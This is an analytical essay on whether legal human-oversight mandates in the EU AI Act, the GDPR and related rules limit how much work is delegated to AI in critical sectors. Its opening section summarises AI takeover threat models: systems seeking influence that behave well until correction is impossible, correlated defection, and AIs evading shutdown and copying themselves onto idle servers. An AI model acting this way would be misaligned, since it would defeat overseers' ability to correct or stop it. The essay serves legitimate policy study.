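# Legal human oversight requirements as limits on AI delegation in critical sectors

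## What oversight mandates are and why they might limit delegation

Human oversight requirements are laws that oblige a person to supervise an automated system, approve what it does, or be able to stop it. Such laws apply to airliners, prescription drugs, power grids and a growing number of government decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that the researcher Ben Green has compiled more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in decisions by public bodies.

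An oversight mandate is a binding legal requirement for human oversight of an AI system. It may limit delegation, which means letting an AI system take a decision or action that a person would otherwise take. For example, a hospital delegates when it lets software set a drug dose without a doctor. Hardly any legislature wrote its mandate to limit how much of a society's work machines do, but some mandates may have that effect. Any upper limit on delegation is a cap, even if nobody intended it. Caps are of interest because some researchers think the danger from AI depends partly on how much essential work AI systems are doing when something goes wrong.

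### In, on and over the loop

Lawyers and engineers usually describe a human overseer's position with the metaphor of a loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the system decides by default but they can intervene.

Baum and Laux give the example of a partly self-driving car. The car waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, so the driver is in the loop. It reroutes around a traffic jam by itself, but the driver can overrule it, so for routing the driver is on the loop. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but the driver may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Baum and Laux call this third position "anticipatory".

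Setting the limits in advance is often called "over the loop", though usage varies. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, uses a separate term, "human in command", for the person who defines the goals and safety limits within which the AI operates.

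The practical difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. Engineers have long ranked automation by level. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. Baum and Laux point out that moving up this one level reverses the default. If the human is absent or overloaded, the process stops at level 5 but continues at level 6.

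### The fear of a joint failure

The worry that makes caps on delegation important comes largely from two essays. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how developers train AI by searching through huge numbers of candidate behaviours and keeping those that score well. Some of these behaviours may come from systems that seek influence for its own sake, which would also score well because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

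Such systems would behave well for as long as people could correct them. Once society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", they would no longer benefit from behaving well. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a period of strain such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail under the shock and make the disturbance larger. More systems then face conditions unlike those of their training and also fail, while frightened people make further mistakes. In another version, there is no visible disaster. Military leaders who still have formal authority give an order to a largely automated force, and nothing happens.

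This story contains two dangers, and the first can occur without the second. In a correlated failure, many AI systems go wrong at the same time for a shared reason, such as a common underlying model. This can happen without any intent on their part. In a correlated defection, the systems also act together against the people they serve. A person who can take over the controls helps in both cases, but in the second the systems may try to stop that person.

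Christiano returned to the question of whether delegation could be reversed in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. He imagined a world that had handed its work to 100 billion AI workers. People there would have no other workforce, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumes only that AI systems match people at work that can be done remotely from a computer. Other arguments about AI takeover often assume a machine far cleverer than any human, which puts many readers off. Karnofsky instead estimates how many human-level systems could run at once. If training the first such system takes $10^{30}$ computing operations and running it takes $10^{14}$ operations a second, the hardware that trained it can supply $10^{16}$ seconds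 of its labour, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, without any more chips.

Karnofsky grants that people's ability to switch off the servers would make things harder for the AI systems. But he expects that people will by then have put AI to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps in direct control of robots and weapons. The systems could wait, mostly behaving well, while they found human allies and property where they could run safe from shutdown. Having separate AIs at rival companies and governments would not help much if the systems were willing to coordinate with one another. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

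*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how humans could lose control of institutions gradually, without a sudden break. It argues that institutions stay roughly in line with human interests partly because they need human workers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions have less reason to serve those interests, and the formal means of controlling them also weaken. On this view, the share of work done by humans matters even if every AI system functions as designed.

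### The hopeful argument

Christiano doubts that unaided humans could withstand a cascade without a deliberate, large-scale effort to depend less on brittle machines, and he warns that this effort might be very expensive. Oversight mandates may already require some of it, for unrelated reasons. The argument is that a joint failure is decisive only if AI systems hold so many essential functions that people cannot take them back in time. The law keeps qualified people in critical jobs in aviation, medicine and electricity. As long as it does, AI would not hold enough functions for a joint failure to be decisive, however capable it becomes.

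That last condition matters most because many other limits on delegation, such as customers' distrust or engineers' caution, should ease as the machines improve, but a legal requirement stays in force until someone changes it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, gives an example from defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The law rules out moving people from in the loop to on the loop, whatever the technology can do. This is a single case, and the study presents it as unusual.

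The claim that law slows AI down has wider support. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. A follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, counts regulation among the "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic impact. But a speed limit only delays that impact, and the hopeful argument needs a lasting limit on delegation. The follow-up also separates its argument about slow diffusion from its argument about misuse, which relies on resilience, meaning defences spread across society.

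The argument also works better against Christiano's scenario than against Karnofsky's. Christiano's cascade runs through jobs that AI systems already hold, so keeping people in those jobs would directly affect it. Karnofsky considers a world that deliberately restricts human-level AI to a small part of its computing power, and still finds it dangerous. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped system could break into idle servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and earn the money to run more copies. A law requiring two pilots in a cockpit does not address that risk.

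### A side effect of other aims

Safety is the most familiar reason lawmakers require human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, describes the human oversight article of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. In one example of such risks, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong. Among accusations that a person had reviewed, 44 percent were still wrong. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

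Oversight mandates are also meant to protect individual rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, treats oversight as a protection against opaque or discriminatory decisions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Oversight could always meet that standard even if the number of automated decisions doubled each year.

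Liability is another reason for oversight mandates, because courts and regulators want someone to answer for a bad result. Crootof and colleagues describe how the nearest human can be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent. A person included to take the blame does not necessarily slow the machine.

Some of the strictest mandates predate the debate over delegating to AI. The 1949 and 1968 international conventions on road traffic require every vehicle to have a driver able to control it. Prescription laws allow only certain professionals to prescribe drugs, so a human must still write the prescription when software recommends a drug. Crootof and colleagues conclude that the law's influence on whether people stay in automated systems is often incidental.

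They do list two purposes that come close to an intended cap on automation. Lawmakers may want a person in the process because people are slow, as with a proposal to require human approval of individual trades in high-frequency markets, or they may want to protect jobs. Neither purpose concerns joint failure, but both concern the amount of automation as well as its quality. A cap that is only a by-product of safety law is more vulnerable, because once a regulator decides that the machine is safer alone, safety becomes a reason to repeal the rule.

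### Staffing, approval and override rules

Mandates differ in what they fix, and only one kind limits the volume of AI decisions even in principle.

An approval rule requires a person to confirm a decision before it takes effect, so reviewers' time limits how many decisions a system can make. If $N$ reviewers each work $h$ hours a day and spend $t$ minutes on a decision, at most $60Nh/t$ decisions can take effect each day. A hundred reviewers working eight hours, at six minutes a decision, can approve 8,000. Some businesses could not operate under such a rule. According to the PDPC, the ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would occupy more than 800 people at all times, and Grab chose not to involve humans in these decisions. The limit weakens as $t$ falls. If the hundred reviewers spend six seconds on each decision instead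 of six minutes, they can approve 480,000 a day, and if one click can approve a whole batch, the limit more or less disappears.

A staffing rule sets how many qualified people must be present, such as two pilots on an airliner. It limits how many aircraft can fly at once, since each needs a crew, but not how much of each flight the autopilot handles. It still helps against a joint failure because it keeps trained people at the controls, and Christiano's turning point depends on whether society could still recover from such a failure.

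Under an override rule, a person must be able to monitor a system and stop it, but doesn't have to approve each decision. One supervisor can therefore oversee ten decisions an hour or ten million, unless the law also fixes how many systems a supervisor may watch. Baum and Laux read the EU AI Act's oversight article as a rule of this type, and they argue that a well-prepared overseer with a working stop switch may protect people better than a clerk who clicks "approve" all day. They may well be right, and if so, an override rule protects people better than a rule requiring approval of each decision but limits delegation less.

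Whether a particular mandate caps delegation comes down to four questions.

Oversight mandates can be grouped into staffing, approval and override rules, depending on what they require the human to do. The type of rule determines whether a mandate can cap the volume of work delegated to AI.

The scope of an oversight rule depends on how lawmakers define the task. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car between floors, lifts have been fully automatic since they stopped having operators, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is a human in the loop. Similarly, a rule about final decisions can exclude all the automated steps that come before them.

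Human review can fail if reviewers have too little time to check, or if they fall into automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" can describe a person who has no evident effect on the decision.

Most participants in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* considered a human in the loop the norm today, but many expected a move to human-on-the-loop oversight. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at first and then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

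## Reading what the law requires the human to do

Whether a company may "release the human" step by step depends on the wording of the law that applies to it. The broadest wording is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. The Act regulates these systems more strictly than any others it allows, and they include safety components of regulated products and software that screens job applicants. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties start to apply in December 2027.

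### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The article has five paragraphs in the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Because this duty concerns design, a provider can breach it before anyone starts overseeing the system.

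Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after other safeguards. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act does not name human autonomy as a purpose, although earlier EU ethics guidelines linked oversight to it. This omission matters for limits on AI delegation because a provider with a very safe system can argue that it needs little oversight. If the purpose were to keep people in charge for its own sake, the duty would stay the same however safe the system became.

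Paragraph 3 strengthens that argument. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" but sets no minimum. The provider builds the measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
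- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

All five are abilities, and none obliges the overseer to act in a particular case. A bank could run a credit-scoring system for a month without its overseer changing a score, and the bank would still comply if the overseer understood the system and could have stepped in.

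Some of these abilities depend on companies that the deployer never deals with. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank's software and compliance teams on a hiring system built on another company's general-purpose model. The provider of such a system may not get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier, and then cannot pass it on to the deployer. The deployer may therefore struggle to oversee the system, even with a working stop button.

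Unlike the rest, paragraph 5 sets an approval rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring two reviewers instead of one halves the number of matches the same staff can approve.

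The double check applies in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Legislators can therefore remove the only cap in Article 14 without amending the article, and they can do so in the fields where there is probably the most reason to use face recognition on a large scale.

### The deployer's duties and the penalties

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which include assigning oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, lists the related duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, check that the input data are relevant and representative, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise, which is the only point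 at which the deployer has to act rather than be ready to act.

Article 26 does not specify how many systems one person may oversee, so a trained employee with the authority to stop a system could be responsible for one or for fifty. Corrêa and colleagues also find no provisions on how a deployer should organise oversight or how long it should last.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a provider that fails to meet Article 14 can be fined under Article 99. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to deployers that breach Article 26. To avoid the fine, a company has to make oversight possible, but it can do that while delegating as much as it likes.

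### Why Article 14 is mostly an override rule

Apart from the biometric check, Article 14 allows the system to continue when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux call an approval requirement a "gate" and a power to intervene a "switch". They argue that oversight in the Act's sense is always a switch, because a person acting as an overseer is not a required step in each decision.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, also reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification apply the same standard. Under the draft, adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Saying that no human has to be present is slightly too strong, since Article 26 requires the deployer to assign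 somebody, but the Act doesn't say that this person must be watching at the moment of decision.

The word "effectively" might still imply some limit on volume. If a system alerts an overseer to doubtful cases, which make up a share $a$ of all decisions, and each alert takes $t$ minutes to handle, the overseer can keep up with $60/(at)$ decisions an hour. At five minutes an alert and one alert per hundred decisions, that is 1,200 decisions an hour. If a regulator insisted that overseers keep up, the requirement would act as an implicit staffing ratio.

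Such a limit would loosen as the machine improved. When only one decision in 10,000 triggers an alert, the same person can cover 120,000 decisions an hour. An approval rule does not loosen automatically, because the number of confirmations stays the same however good the machine is, although reviewers may be tempted to hurry.

It would also fail when it was needed most. If a fault in a shared underlying model pushed the alert rate back up to one in a hundred, the overseer of those 120,000 decisions would receive 1,200 alerts an hour and could deal with only 12. Even that assumes the system still flags its own doubtful cases, which nobody could count on in a correlated defection.

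### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, starts from the opposite default. In principle, it requires a human to take part in decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Article 22, which the European Commission has proposed changing, gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it is "based solely on automated processing".

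The article has three exceptions that let an organisation fully automate the decision: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person consents. Under the UK's version of the GDPR, people can then demand human intervention, a chance to express their views, and a way to contest the decision, according to *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils. The number of reviewers an organisation needs in these cases depends on how many people complain, and can be very small.

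An organisation can also avoid Article 22 by involving a human, since the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. This gives it a reason to keep human involvement to the minimum that will count. In guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), European data protection authorities warn that an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement".

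*Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, shows when a hiring process might fall outside the rules on automated decisions. In one example, it does so because people make the final decision to progress or reject each candidate. They must be involved in the decision on every candidate, including those with low scores. Otherwise, the software alone rejects the candidates nobody reviewed. Experts' work designing and configuring the scoring model does not count as involvement in the decision.

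A reviewer who oversees decisions in name only may still go unnoticed. Laux and Ruschemeier write that it remains unclear how much human involvement the law requires, and that outsiders can almost never prove that a human actually made a given decision. If a manager agrees with the software 99 times in 100, the manager may be rubber-stamping its outputs, or the software may usually be right.

In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a human nominally make the final decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Lenders use the scores, though a lender's employee can in theory approve a loan despite a bad one. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, rather than just information for the lender, if the lender's decision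 depends decisively on it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this applies even where the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer can satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Even if its overseers are well trained and fully aware of automation bias, a decision may count as automated if the score settles the outcome in practice.

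SCHUFA therefore makes Article 22 a stronger approval rule than its wording suggests, but the article only protects individuals from decisions about them. It does not apply to software that reroutes electricity around a failed line or holds an aircraft at its altitude. Much of the delegated work is of this kind in the sectors where a joint failure of AI systems would be most dangerous.

### Whether "effective" can be enforced

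If Article 14 limits delegation at all, it does so through the word "effectively", so much depends on whether a regulator could prove that oversight was ineffective. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this question for automation bias. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effective oversight requires a provider to check whether its measures work, and they would treat actual automation bias as possible evidence of a breach. They reject the narrower reading, under which a warning in the manual would be enough, but see a considerable risk that providers will adopt it. No court has yet had to choose between these readings.

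The duty also falls partly on the wrong party. Tiredness, workload, training and accountability affect how far people defer to a machine, and the deployer controls most of these, but the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's obligations. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence" and "training" in Article 26 should also cover automation bias, though they call this reading plausible rather than certain.

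Bias is also hard to prove. One bad decision rarely shows it, since careful reviewers also make mistakes, and recreating the working conditions in an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who study the records, including the time stamps on decisions. If a log showed one person clearing 400 files in an hour, or nine seconds a file, an expert could cite that pace as evidence of inadequate review.

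An expert would often also need to know the right answer, and there may not be one. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider promises that its software will select minority groups at no less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. The software then invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. If the overseer lets the result stand, that could be automation bias or a reasonable judgement, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law does not settle the question with a fixed ratio and has relied more on context and judicial intuition.

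Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the Act does not address the opposite error, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. A provider worried about fines might design its system to encourage such rejections. They suggest that the omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as decision-making power does not shift to AI. If that is right, this choice is the closest Article 14 comes to an intended cap on delegation. However, they infer it from the text, and they find little in the Act's legislative history to explain why automation bias was included.

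Bauer is more pessimistic about enforcement. A regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person could catch an error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) anticipates a range of methods, from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. Laux and Ruschemeier think testing every oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on all high-risk systems.

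Much of this will depend on technical standards. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard under the Act, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A standard called EN 18229-1 was to cover human oversight, logging and transparency. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers to that plan. The drafters have since split the work. Part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, the European standards committee, now covers logging, and a new Part 3 covers oversight. The German standards institute DIN published an English version of the Part 3 draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until October.

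The table of contents that DIN published suggests that the drafters take some of the criticism seriously. It has headings for the time available to react, for overload, and for both raising awareness of automation bias and testing for it. A firm testing requirement would answer part of Laux and Ruschemeier's complaint.

The same table of contents supports the view that Article 14 is an override rule. The general categories of oversight it lists are continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. One heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Only the part on remote biometric identification has a heading about blocking outputs that nobody has reviewed. The draft may change before adoption, but a later version that required approval of every decision would be surprising.

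The strictest recent statement of what a reviewer must be is in a British parliamentary report, which isn't law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its finding on automated decisions that "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee argues that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission to disagree and the practical power to act on that disagreement in the time available.

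Independence may be harder to secure than training. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who oversees a warning system. After long use, the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system's predictions. The clinician can still override the system but no longer has a fully separate standard to judge it by. Under the committee's test, years of experience with a system might count against a reviewer.

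The committee also objects to AI developers passing liability on to deployers who are less able to prevent harm. It wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's proposals include prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a ban on very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade effective human control. That ban would limit which systems may exist, regardless of how much work is delegated to them. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

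### The case for effectiveness over presence

None of this means that legislators should have written Article 14 of the AI Act as an approval rule. Baum and Laux base their case for a well-prepared overseer, rather than a clerk who clicks "approve", on the wording of two laws. Article 22 of the GDPR requires only a human somewhere in the decision chain, while Article 14 requires someone ready to find problems and able to act on them. Baum and Laux define an overseer as a person who can "substantially reduce" the risks from AI. They call deciding how much reduction is enough a difficult problem and address it in other work.

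They also argue that approvers can make poor overseers, because a person who has to approve each case is part of the process and has a stake in keeping it moving. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) considers an awkward example, in which courts make the judges who use a decision-support tool responsible for overseeing it too. Baum and Laux would add a separate overseer at another level to look for patterns across many cases. They would also design the tool to show where the user's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

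This is persuasive as an argument about protecting people from bad decisions, provided that somebody enforces the standard. The contrast with Article 22 has weakened because the court in SCHUFA looked past the human's formal role. Baum and Laux also concede that moving people from approving to monitoring can make their task harder. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", in which the person left to supervise gets less practice but has to step in when the situation is most difficult.

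Requiring a stop button does little to limit delegation, because the button ends the machine's work without supplying anyone to do it instead. One excellent overseer who has to halt a thousand systems cannot then do a thousand jobs. Rules that require human approval keep more people close to the work, even when those people are worse at catching errors. A society could therefore improve the oversight of each AI system while becoming less able to manage without AI.

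### How to classify a mandate

The distinctions above reduce to a short procedure that works on most oversight mandates.

1. Look for a number of people. If the rule fixes how many qualified people must be present for each machine, site or shift, it is a staffing rule.
2. If it doesn't, suppose that the person does nothing. If the decision cannot take effect, it is an approval rule. If the decision goes ahead, it is an override rule.
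3. Find what the duty attaches to, such as each decision, each system or each complaint. This determines whether the human work grows with the automated work.
4. Work out the cheapest way to comply, including any exceptions. This shows how much of the cap would be left once a company under cost pressure had read the rule carefully.

Paragraph 4 of Article 14 requires that a person be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button". This is an override rule, because the system continues if nobody presses the button. The phrase doesn't specify how many people are needed. The duty attaches to the system, and the cheapest way to comply is to give one trained person the stop buttons for many systems. The only obstacle to this is the requirement that oversight be effective.

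Paragraph 5 requires "at least two natural persons" (legal language for human beings) to approve each identification before the deployer may act on it, so the work grows with every match. The easiest way to comply is to have two people glance quickly at each match. The requirements that the checks be separate and the reviewers competent make this harder to get away with, at least where legislators have not used the exception for police and border authorities.

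A law Virginia passed in 2025 bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement." Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of American human-in-the-loop laws, uses that phrase and places the law among the leanest examples. On its face, the law requires a person to approve each decision. But the phrase alone doesn't say how long the person must spend, what they must know, or whether they must be able to disagree. An official who glances at a screen and clicks is arguably involved. How far the law limits delegation would then depend on whether a court read "involvement" as strictly as the Court of Justice read "solely" in SCHUFA.

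## Checking which systems are covered, and from when

An oversight mandate limits delegation only in the systems it covers, however strictly a court reads a phrase such as "human involvement". A company that keeps its system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class has no duty under Article 14.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It changes when the duties in Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26 begin and which products they cover, but does not amend their text.

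### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the use its provider intends for it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets both grounds.

The product route, in Article 6(1), relies on Annex I, a list of EU safety laws for lifts, toys, medical devices, cars, aircraft and many other products. The AI system must be a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside body if they follow recognised standards, but under the draft guidelines this does not change the AI system's class.

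A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission illustrates the failure test with software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. The software is meant to save fuel, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only learns when a household likes the heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst leave people cold or raise their bill.

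The Omnibus added a similar test to Article 6. AI used only for convenience, efficiency, automation or similar non-safety purposes is not a safety component, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one.

The listed-use route in Article 6(2) depends on whether a system's purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III, which include screening job applicants, deciding school or university admissions, and remote biometric identification. The provider states that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider also classifies the system first, and national authorities can challenge that classification.

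The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Its web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still presented them as a draft in September. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

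Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence how regulators classify systems. The guidelines are the best available evidence of which systems will be covered, although some of their examples are hard to reconcile with one another.

### Safety components in critical infrastructure

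One entry in Annex III covers much of the work that would matter most in a joint failure. It applies to AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not cover food supply or payment systems.

Under the draft guidelines, the operator must also be a "critical entity", meaning one that a government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that the same system is high-risk at a designated operator and outside the entry at any other. This makes sense if the concern is one operator failing alone, but less sense if the concern is correlated failure, because a hundred small operators running the same model could fail together even though none is critical by itself.

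The term "safety component" narrows the entry further. McCann FitzGerald reports that the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Systems that merely inform people, organise work or optimise performance are excluded, as are systems used solely for cybersecurity.

DATUREX's *Recital 55* reproduces the Act's reason for the entry, that a failure could put lives at risk on a large scale. The recital also describes these components as unnecessary for the infrastructure to function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft guidelines, applies this idea to software that detects heavy objects on weak bridges. The software is in scope as an additional safeguard, "comparable to an emergency button".

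On that reading, the entry covers an emergency button but may not cover the system that runs the plant. An AI system that decides how much power each station produces fits the recital's description less well than a fire alarm does, because the grid needs that function at every moment. Anyone drafting a cap on delegation would want the opposite coverage, because a society most needs to be able to return its essential functions to human control.

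The Commission does not apply the idea fully. In its examples, software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is in scope, although a city with such a system presumably relies on it to run the junctions. Software that only analyses traffic flow, without triggering any change, is out of scope.

### The exception for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems with uses listed in Annex III from the high-risk class. Freshfields, a law firm, describes it as a filter that lets a provider declare its own system not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data; improve the result of something a person has already done; look for patterns and deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment; or do work that only prepares for an assessment. The exception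 does not cover systems that profile individuals.

The provider has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

The draft guidelines try to prevent providers from abusing the exception by splitting a decision among several tools. For example, one tool could gather the facts, another rank the options, and a third draft the conclusion, with each provider claiming that its tool is only preparatory. A person at the end of that chain may have little left to decide. According to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exception does not cover the parts of an agentic system, in which several AI components act together towards a goal, if their joint output materially influences a decision. Freshfields adds that a component stays outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely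 separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose.

Bauer's point that a token reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class also holds for capable reviewers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change what the system is for. Human involvement may still be evidence that the system is only preparatory. If it could change the classification, a company could add a token reviewer to leave the high-risk class and avoid the duty to have a capable one.

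McCann FitzGerald expects the exception to matter little for infrastructure. The entry covers only systems that directly protect something, such as a power line or a data centre, and those systems do more than preparatory work.

### Military systems and general-purpose agents

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act where they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor operates them. The Omnibus does not change this exclusion. If a police force or a charity later uses a military system for civilian work, the Act applies to that use.

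The exclusion fully covers one of Christiano's scenarios, in which commanders give an order to a largely automated force and nothing happens. Article 14 does not require that anyone be able to stop such a force. Any limit has to come from national law, international law or the armed forces' own rules.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. An agent that can book travel, write code and operate industrial software has no single purpose, and its provider may never mention a use listed in Annex III. DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because people can use them for anything.

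Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes it. Taken literally, this would make many general-purpose assistants high-risk today, so providers will probably write clearer exclusions and repeat them in every document.

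Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, including the duty to design for human oversight. The Omnibus specifies that the original provider must then supply technical documentation, known failure modes, and access for testing, but it keeps an exemption for providers that have clearly ruled out such a change. A water company that puts an off-the-shelf agent in charge of its pumps could therefore be fully responsible for designing human oversight into a system whose supplier need not disclose how it works.

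### Products governed by their own safety laws

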